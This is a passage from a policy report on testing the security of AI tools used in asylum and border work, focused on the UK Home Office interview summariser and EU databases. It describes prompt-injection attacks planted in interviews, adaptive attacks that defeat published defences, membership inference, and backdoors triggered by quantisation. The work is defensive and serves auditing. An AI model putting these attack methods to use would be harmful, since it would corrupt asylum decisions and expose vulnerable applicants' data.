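US federal agencies have a more direct duty to test under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards. They had a year to comply, after which they must stop using any non-compliant system unless an official grants a waiver.

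Under the memorandum, an American agency that can't get a supplier's model or code must still test the system, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. But the memorandum requires tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and an agency could read that as requiring only accuracy tests. Article 15(5) is clearer about hostile attacks.

### Is a duty without a pass mark enforceable?

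There are good reasons not to set a single numerical limit in law. A limit that makes sense for a face matcher would be meaningless for a dialect recogniser. Providers might also prepare only for the attacks in the official test.

Some critics think the Act already requires too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gained time without fixing the problem. On this view, numerical limits would add to the burden.

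The opposite complaint is that a provider can satisfy a vague duty with a weak test. Suppose two companies sell dialect recognisers to asylum agencies. The first decides in advance that a membership inference attack may find at most 1% of the speakers in its training data, and the second allows 10%, both at the same low false positive rate. If each then measures 6%, the first company fails its own test and the second passes, although the speakers are equally exposed.

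A supervisor could reject the 10% limit as inappropriate for a system that holds asylum applicants' voices. It would need staff who understand the test, and it would have to ask for the documents, because outsiders cannot read them and alert it to a problem. Fines may not help much either, because each EU country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities.

Still, courts can enforce a security duty that sets no numerical threshold. After hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's highest court held in 2023 that, under Article 32 of the GDPR, the theft alone didn't prove the agency's security was inadequate, but the agency had to prove its security was appropriate. An asylum agency sued over a leak from a model would face the same burden, and would need records of what it had tested and why it had considered the result acceptable.

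That gives an agency a reason to set its own limits before it buys anything. It can write into the contract which attacks the supplier must test, what access the testers will have and the highest attack success rate it will accept. Both dialect companies would then have to meet the same limit.

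## What testing of asylum and border systems has been made public?

US government bodies have published attack tests of face matchers and morph detectors, but the UK Home Office has published only general evaluations of its asylum tools. Most of what the public knows about the security of the EU's border databases comes from audits of ordinary computer security. No asylum agency appears to have published an attack test of its language model, though an agency can test its systems against strict limits without publishing the results.

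### The pilot and the checks in live use

The Home Office tested its summariser in two eight-week phases in 2024. It used two decision-making units that were available at the time and weren't meant to be representative. Sixty officials used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15 other officials. Specialists had withdrawn the summaries for 9% of cases, so officials worked on those cases without the tool.

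The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from the pilot and found their quality similar in both groups. However, the officials had only seen summaries that had passed a check, so the pilot can't show what happens when a faulty summary reaches an official. According to the evaluation, 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so that is about six people.

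Figures from live use came out piecemeal, in parliamentary answers, ministers' letters and replies to freedom of information requests. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* brought them together in October 2026. Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. The experts also examined 56 summaries at a second stage and failed 30, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Open Rights Group says it is unclear how the experts decided that a summary had failed.

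It is also unclear how the two stages relate. If the second stage covered all 45 summaries that failed the first, plus 11 others, and its results were final, then 30 of the 203 summaries failed overall (15%). If it covered only summaries that had passed the first stage, 75 failed (37%).

If the experts chose the 203 at random, the true failure rate at the first stage was probably between 17% and 28%. Even 17% is well above the pilot's 9%, but the tool didn't necessarily get worse. The pilot used "technical specialists" and the later checks used "subject matter experts", who may have applied a stricter standard or noticed omissions that only someone who knows asylum casework would spot.

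Open Rights Group puts the sample at about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. A random sample of 203 gives about as precise an error rate for 70,000 cases as for 7,000, so the small percentage has little effect on that estimate. The bigger problem is that these checks left the other 99.7% of summaries unexamined. If 22% of all the summaries would have failed, about 15,500 were faulty, and the experts found 45 of them.

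The policy search tool is now checked even less. In April, Home Office minister Alex Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing it and that staff could report errors to a dedicated inbox. Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August another minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

### Why these figures say little about attacks

All of these tests check accuracy on ordinary cases. None of the eight findings in the summary of Open Rights Group's investigation concerns a deliberate attack, and the Home Office's own evaluation does not cover deliberate attacks either.

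Random sampling would also be a poor way to discover an attack. Suppose that a smuggling network had manipulated 20 of the 70,000 summaries (an invented number). The chance that a random sample of 203 would include even one of them is

1 − (1 − 203/70,000)²⁰ ≈ 6%

An expert who did come across one might put the omission down to ordinary error.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether the Home Office has run attack tests in private. It has refused to explain how it tests the tools for quality, according to Open Rights Group, and it has released the tools' data protection impact assessments only in redacted form. Illingworth tried to get round this by rebuilding the summariser's prompt, sitting the interview himself and running the prompt a hundred times to see how the output changed. An experiment like this can show how much a similar tool varies but not how the real one behaves, since a few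 different words in the prompt could change the result.

### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office says trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the AI tools only to navigate interview records and policy information. It says it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has promised to publish updated evaluations. It gave this reply to WIRED, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), and a similar one to the Guardian, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim.

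Having officials read the whole transcript solves part of the problem, because they can notice a contradiction that the summary left out. But the pilot found that officials with a summary spent 32% less time reviewing transcripts, and nobody has published a test of whether they still catch what the summary omits. Officials may also lack experience. Electronic Immigration Network reports that, according to an official inspection, asylum decision-makers who left the job had typically done it for only about 11 months. Careful reading also can't stop somebody else from copying the transcripts.

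The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may inspect the tools. The inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information about them while choosing next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny. The inspector wouldn't confirm that the tools are under consideration, but pointed to last year's finding that one tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied".

### Audits of the EU's border databases

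More is known about the databases behind Europe's borders, partly because of a leak. The Schengen Information System (SIS) lets police and border guards across Europe share alerts about people, including suspected criminals and people staying illegally. In December 2023, EDPS auditors spent two days at eu-LISA, which runs SIS. They examined access control, network security, incident handling and how long the system keeps data.

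The public summary, EDPS's *Audit Report on Large-Scale IT System Concerned* (2025), describes this scope but lists no findings. It states that eu-LISA must carry out every recommendation to comply with the law, and must report on progress every three months. This implies that the audit found problems, but the summary does not show their extent.

In July 2025, Bloomberg and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, published findings from a confidential 2024 EDPS report, apparently the full version of the same audit. The report identified thousands of security flaws of "high" severity. The contractor, Sopra Steria, took between eight months and five and a half years to deal with problems after eu-LISA told it about them, according to Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities*. eu-LISA also faced criticism for not informing its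 management board, according to Agence Europe's *Schengen Information System*.

Statewatch's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (2025) quotes the auditors' finding that an "excessive number" of accounts had administrator-level access, which insiders could exploit. Each additional account adds to the risk. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance per year that its owner misuses it or someone steals the password, and that these events are independent (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one incident in a year would be about 2% with 20 such accounts and 39% with 500.

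None of this proves that anyone took data. The European Commission said there was no evidence of theft and that nobody had notified it of a breach, according to Agence Europe's *Security flaws in Schengen Information System* (2025).

The EDPS also audits other databases. In October 2022 it inspected SIS, the Visa Information System and Eurodac, the asylum fingerprint database, and made 37 recommendations. Separate audits of the visa database and Eurodac followed in 2024 and 2025, according to eu-LISA's *Data Protection Office Annual Work Report 2025* (2026), which also records three personal data breaches at the agency in 2025. eu-LISA's *Annual Activity Report 2025* gives an implementation rate of 98% for audit recommendations overall. This is only partly reassuring, because the rate counts trivial and serious recommendations alike. In October 2025, eu-LISA's data protection officer was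 still reporting to a board committee on open recommendations from the 2022 and 2023 audits.

### Why a stolen login can reveal more than a model

Someone who attacks a model usually gets fragments or probabilities, while someone who copies a database gets complete records with names attached. Suppose an agency has fine-tuned a model on 5,000 interviews, and a membership inference attack recognises 8% of the people in the training data. The attacker could confirm that 400 people had claimed asylum, but would already need something close to each person's record. An administrator's login to the interview archive could provide all 5,000 interviews, including those of people the attacker had never heard of. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

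A login may also let an intruder change records. If a smuggler could delete a client's alert from a border database, the client wouldn't need a mask or a morphed photo, because the officer would see nothing suspicious even if the face matcher identified the client correctly.

An agency therefore shouldn't spend its whole testing budget on the model while old flaws in the database remain unfixed. Testing the model could come first if the database were well protected but hundreds of contractors could query a model trained on its contents, because fixing the database wouldn't stop the model from leaking them.

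### Would publishing the results help attackers?

The *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) from the UK's information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers a request for information about how the Home Office's case prioritisation tool, IPIC, worked. The Home Office argued that people who knew how the tool sorted cases could make sure their own got a low priority. The requester replied that, to do this, migrants would need to see the tool's recommendations, know how much weight each factor carried, and be able to control those factors.

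The Commissioner sided with the Home Office, reasoning that information released to one person is available to everyone. That seems defensible for the sorting rules. The Home Office says IPIC applies rules and is "not trained", so an attacker has no training data to poison. The obvious way to manipulate the tool is then to change the details it sorts by, and someone who knew the rules would know which details to change.

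The security argument is weaker for test results. A smuggler who knows that 22% of summaries failed a review still doesn't know what a client should say at interview. The government also doesn't always cite security when it withholds evaluations. In June 2026, the ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold information about how it had evaluated its asylum AI pilots. The ICO's grounds were that the information concerned the formulation of policy and had been supplied in confidence (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

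Critics say secrecy prevents outside checks. Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the ICO in 2025 that outsiders could not verify whether IPIC and a tool for reviewing GPS tags were accurate or lawful, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. The Open Rights Group also alleges that the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings. The Home Office tried to withhold a report that found age estimation least accurate for migrants from countries such as Eritrea and Sudan, but the report was leaked, according to The Week's *The UK’s AI experiment on children seeking asylum*.

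The SIS audit supports arguments for both secrecy and disclosure. Publishing the location of thousands of open flaws would have been reckless. But some problems stayed open for years while few people knew about them, so outsiders could not press for repairs.

An agency doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could give an independent auditor full access and publish a summary, deciding item by item what to hold back:

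| Information | Use to an attacker | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks and the location of open flaws | High | Only the auditor and the people fixing them |
| Prompts and sorting rules | Moderate to high | The auditor, and a court or regulator if needed |
| Attack success rates | Some, since they show which route is weakest | Publish after repairs, or give a range |
| Types of attack tried, number of attempts and the testers' access | Low | Publish |
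| Number of serious flaws and how long they have been open | Low, if the summary doesn't say where they are | Publish |

Parts of this already happen elsewhere. For example, NIST keeps morphing methods secret, and the US selfie tests don't name the companies. The EDPS summary gave the scope of the audit but left out the outcome, which shows how such an arrangement can fall short. Including the number of high-severity flaws and the age of the oldest would have alerted lawmakers without helping a hacker much.

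The auditor also has to be independent, and the agency under audit shouldn't have final control over the summary. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit of its asylum tools, according to Open Rights Group. The updated evaluations it has promised could still settle some questions at almost no risk. If the Home Office used them to define a fail and explain how the second stage worked, outsiders could tell whether the overall failure rate was nearer 15% or 37%. If it also listed the types of attack testers had tried, the public would know for the first time whether they had tried any.

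## How much does a passed test prove?

A test in which every attack fails can't show that a system is safe, because it covers only some of the possible attacks. It can still support a useful claim if the testers report how many different attacks they tried and how much effort they put in.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose testers write 300 fictional interviews, plant an instruction in each one to add a false statement to the summary, and find that none of the instructions works (an invented result). The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

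(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is about 5%. Testers who see 300 failures and no successes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. After n independent failures and no successes, the limit is roughly 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes this would allow in 70,000 attempts |
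|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 6,700 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 70 |

A 1% attack success rate could mean 700 false summaries across the Home Office summariser's estimated 70,000 cases, but only if every interview contained an attack. If 200 applicants tried one, the same rate would mean two false summaries.

The limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If the testers wrote all 300 instructions in English, they learned little about an instruction that an interpreter translates from Tigrinya. If they tested only instructions to add something, they learned little about instructions to leave something out.

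The attempts also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one prompt are not. Suppose the testers used ten transcripts and ran each one 30 times. If the attack always works on 10% of interviews and never on the rest, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten transcripts is vulnerable. The attack would then fail in all 300 runs, although its true success rate is 10%.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of attempts,

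n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per transcript, and ρ measures how alike runs of the same transcript are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 19 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 14%. When every run fails, the results give no way to estimate ρ. The cautious choice is to count only the ten transcripts, which puts the limit at 26%.

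Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show what happens when an attacker can try again. When NIST tested attacks on AI agents, repeating each attack raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict rare unwanted behaviour from a small test. Testers measure how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, rather than recording only success or failure. With 1,000 queries, they can see how much this probability rises between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. They then extend the trend to the top 0.001%, the level that matters when people send 100,000 queries. The forecasts depend on which queries the testers choose. They also suit accidents better than attacks, since an attacker doesn't pick queries at random.

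### Attackers who change their methods

Attackers who know about a defence will look for something it doesn't stop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed to beat these defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on a small open model. Some of the defences that did best against a fixed set of attacks let through up to 50% of attacks adapted to them.

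According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, but this is slow and difficult, so they often test less rigorously than they should.

Defences outside the model may last longer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to that result, because the attacks built on one another. The filter's task was also fairly easy, since the researchers had planted the secrets and software could presumably search for them. A filter of this kind can't check whether a summary reports contradictions correctly.

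The 90% figure probably overstates the danger from asylum applicants. Attackers normally adapt by seeing the results of earlier attempts, but UK applicants never see their summaries. A caseworker who can query the tool is much more like the attackers in these studies. Testers should therefore report two results. The first, from a fixed set of attacks, is useful for comparing versions of the tool. The second should come from testers who know the prompt and the filters and can keep adjusting their attacks.

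The second result depends on how much effort the testers make. OWASP's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit that specialises in software security, advises testers of evasion attacks to continue until they have spent as much effort as the likely attacker would. Testers can match the effort of an unscrupulous adviser working for a weekend, but not that of a foreign intelligence service. In a public competition that NIST helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and few agencies could pay for a search on that scale.

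Even a huge search could miss a prompt that triggers unwanted behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that such a prompt exists whenever a model has any chance of behaving that way. They still consider testing worthwhile because it can make an attack too difficult for many attackers. But they suggest that organisations that trust models with high-stakes work may need measures beyond testing, such as limiting what a successful attack could reach.

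### Failed attacks, measured leaks and proofs

| Evidence | What an agency can claim | What it can't claim |
|---|---|---|
| A failed attack | These testers, with this access and this much effort, didn't succeed | That a better attack would fail |
| A measured lower bound on leakage | The model leaks at least this much | That it leaks no more |
| A mathematical guarantee | No attack can exceed this limit, if the assumptions hold | Anything about harms the guarantee doesn't cover |

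A lower bound is most useful when it is high. If a sound privacy audit shows that ε is at least 2, that result still holds when a later attack fails.

A guarantee is the strongest of the three, but it can be too loose to matter, as differential privacy is when ε is 10. It can also cover the wrong data. Training a summariser with an ε of 1 would protect the interviews in its training data, but not the interview a caseworker gives it today or the copy kept in a log.

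Engineers in fields such as avionics can use formal verification to prove that software meets its specification. No comparable guarantee is available against prompt injection in a large language model. Vassilev and colleagues note that formal verification is so expensive that engineers mainly use it where regulations require it, and that researchers haven't yet scaled it to today's large models.

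An agency can make two simpler guarantees, both described earlier: the model is never trained on case files, and it is never given another applicant's file. Checking training records and software design would establish both, and this costs less than attacking the model and proves more. It makes sense to do these checks first and spend the budget for attacks on the remaining risks.

### A test programme for the interview summariser

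A programme for the Home Office summariser, or one like it, could have six steps.

1. Write the threat model. For this tool, it would include applicants who speak an instruction at interview, interpreters and staff who can alter a transcript, and anyone who can open the logs.
2. Set the acceptance limits and the size of each test before seeing any results.
3. Test before launch, using the model version, prompt, settings and filters that officials will use. OWASP advises sending attacks through the whole system instead of straight to the model, and including harmless inputs to check that the defences don't spoil ordinary work. It also advises reporting every threat that nobody tested as a finding in its own right.
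4. Repeat the relevant tests after any change. A new prompt or model calls for the injection tests again. Training on new data calls for leak and poisoning tests, and a new supplier calls for all of them, including checks on who can open the logs.
5. Monitor the tool in use, by checking logs for signs of attack and comparing a random sample of summaries with the full transcripts.
6. Stop using the tool when it crosses a limit agreed in advance, and have officials work from the transcripts until someone has fixed and retested it.

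The limits might look like this. All the figures are invented, and an agency could reasonably choose stricter ones.

| Risk | Limit | What it takes to show it |
|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction adds a false statement | Below 1%, with 95% confidence | About 300 different transcripts with no successes, or 473 with one |
| A planted instruction removes a contradiction | Less than 2 percentage points above the rate of chance differences | About 760 transcripts, if the chance rate is 6% and the measured increase is zero |
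| Another applicant's details reach the model | Never | A check of the access rules, then tests with canaries |
| The parameters contain case files | Never | A check of the developers' training records |

The second test needs the paired transcripts described earlier, and more of them, because summaries sometimes lose a contradiction by chance.

If the developers did fine-tune the model on case files, the last row would have to change. The agency would then need limits for canary exposure and membership inference, and a simulated poisoning attack to find out how many false records the training can withstand.

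Setting the limits early matters because repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a prompt, and attacks succeed 1% of the time against each. Each version has a 5% chance of withstanding all 300 attacks in a test, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will. The team should keep some transcripts secret from the developers and use them only once, on the version it wants to launch.

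A stopping rule has to distinguish ordinary errors from security failures. For ordinary errors, suppose the agency accepts a 5% failure rate, checks 100 random summaries a week and suspends the tool if 11 or more fail. If the true rate stays at 5%, the chance of a needless suspension is about 1% each week. If the rate doubles to 10%, the check has a 42% chance of catching the increase in the first week, and at 22% it is almost certain to. A needless suspension takes up some of officials' time but doesn't put anyone in danger.

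Sampling will miss most rare attacks, so it would be a mistake to wait for the rate of security failures to rise before acting. One confirmed case of an applicant's details reaching the wrong person should be enough to suspend the tool. OWASP similarly warns testers not to dismiss a severe outcome just because it rarely appeared in testing.

The agency also needs to record which model version and prompt produced each summary. If a version turns out to be faulty, the agency can then find the cases it affected and have someone reread those transcripts. Without that record, it could fix the tool and leave wrong decisions in place.

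### What OWASP and MITRE provide

Testers can take a list of attacks from the AI Testing Guide, the first version of which OWASP (2025) published in November 2025. Its 32 tests cover four layers of a system: the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. They include tests for indirect prompt injection, poisoned training sets, fine-tuning poisoning, membership inference and over-reliance on AI.

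MITRE ATLAS, run by an American non-profit that does research for the US government, is a catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques, with possible defences and case studies. A tester could use ATLAS to write the threat model, then use the OWASP guide to choose tests for each threat.

According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the catalogue now grades each technique by the evidence behind it. The lowest grade, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research setting. The other grades are "demonstrated" and "realized", and "realized" means attackers have used the technique in real incidents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE updates the catalogue monthly and has begun to write playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

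The grades could mislead an asylum agency that used them to rank its risks. A technique can stay at "feasible" because nobody uses it or because nobody has caught the people who do. A company whose chatbot gives away passwords may well find out and report it, but a secret police force that used membership inference to identify refugees would have no reason to tell anyone, and the agency might never notice.

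An agency can't use either aid to determine how much risk is acceptable. Under OWASP's advice, a system fails a test if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, so the agency has to judge both the harm and the likelihood. It also has to decide whose safety counts. A supplier might rate the leak of one village name as minor even though it could endanger the applicant's brother, who still lives there. An agency could also run all 32 tests and still learn little if it used only five English transcripts for each.

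### Testing without causing a leak

A security test can itself expose applicants' data. OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that AI developers often work with real, sensitive data, whereas ordinary software developers usually test with fake data. It recommends keeping the sensitive data in separate areas that only the people who need it can enter.

Fictional case files avoid most of the problem and are good enough for injection and disclosure tests. The testers should attack an isolated copy of the system that can connect only to a server they control. They can then see whether a planted link would have leaked data, without sending anything to a stranger.

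Membership tests on a model that has already trained on real interviews are harder to do safely, because the testers need some of those interviews. The LiRA test described earlier adds another risk, because it would use each interview to train 128 shadow models, any of which could leak it. The testers should delete these models afterwards. They should report how many people the attack identified but not their names, because a list of correct guesses would reveal who had applied for asylum.

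Separating the testers' roles limits the harm any one of them could do. The person who attacks the model shouldn't have access to the interview archive, and someone else can check whether an extracted name is real. This also makes the test more like a real attack, since an outsider wouldn't have the archive either.

If a test extracts a real applicant's details, the testers should stop as soon as they have shown that the attack works. One record is enough to show this, and extracting more would only create more copies of personal data. They should tell the agency which case the details came from, so that it can judge the danger to the applicant. For the repair, they need to keep the attack, the model version and the settings, but not the applicant's words.

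They then have to delete the extracted text everywhere, including screenshots, test logs, emails and backups. A second person should confirm the deletion. If a supplier hosts the model, its logs may also contain a copy, so before the test begins, the agency should agree with the supplier on how to delete it.

### When a supplier hosts the model

An agency that rents a model can test how it behaves but can't examine its parameters or the supplier's systems. Contract terms can fill some of these gaps.

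| Question | Can the agency test it? | Contract term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do planted instructions change summaries? | Yes, with fictional interviews | Permission to attack the service, and a test copy with the same settings |
| Has the supplier changed the model? | Partly, by regularly repeating a fixed set of tests | A fixed version, notice of any change and time to retest |
| Does the model have a backdoor? | Only by trying suspected triggers | Results of the supplier's own scans, and records of who trained the model |
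| Do interviews stay in the supplier's logs? | No | A maximum storage time, checked by an independent auditor |
| Does the supplier train on interviews? | A canary that reappears in a later model would be strong evidence, but its absence would prove little | A ban on training with the agency's data |
| Has someone broken into the supplier? | Usually not | Prompt notice of incidents, and access to the relevant logs |

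The contract should define "version" carefully. Suppliers often make a model cost less to run by storing its parameters less precisely, a form of compression called quantisation. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can build a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once compressed. A test of the full model therefore doesn't cover the compressed one, and an agency that only sends text and reads answers may not be able to tell which one it is using.

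The agency also needs the right to suspend the service without a penalty, or its stopping rule could be very expensive to follow. A large supplier may refuse to change its standard terms for one small agency, but several agencies buying together might persuade it. If the supplier won't say how long it keeps interviews, the agency should assume it keeps them indefinitely and decide whether the tool is still worth using.

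### Can a caseworker catch what the test missed?

The Home Office relies on trained officials to make the decisions, and human review stops some attacks. An official would notice gibberish, a summary in the wrong language or a sentence that urges her to grant the claim. She could also check a suspicious statement against the transcript, especially if the summary gave a page number for each statement.

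An omission is harder to catch because the summary gives an official nothing to check. If a summary leaves out one of two conflicting dates, it reads like the summary of a consistent interview, and only the transcript shows that anything is missing. An official who reads the whole transcript carefully may find the second date, but then the summary saves her less time. Officials therefore become less likely to catch omissions as an agency relies more on summaries to save time.

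An attacker might also target the reviewer. OWASP advises testing whether false urgency, confusion or fatigue from repeated approvals can get a bad output past reviewers who would normally catch it.

Agencies can measure how well officials' review works. They could give one group of officials fictional cases in which some summaries omit a contradiction, and give a second group only the transcripts. Suppose the officials with summaries find 60% of the omitted contradictions and those without find 85% (invented figures). Review would then reduce a 1% attack success rate to 0.4%, a useful reduction, but the test would also show that the summaries made officials worse at finding contradictions. The agency should tell officials that it runs such tests, but not which cases are fictional, and should keep the tests separate from live casework.

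Ordinary software could help catch omissions by listing every date, place and name in the transcript and highlighting those the summary leaves out, without using a language model that a planted instruction could mislead. The list of omissions would be long, since a good summary omits most details. The software would also miss contradictions that don't involve a date, place or name, such as when an applicant first says he saw his father's arrest and later says he only heard about it.
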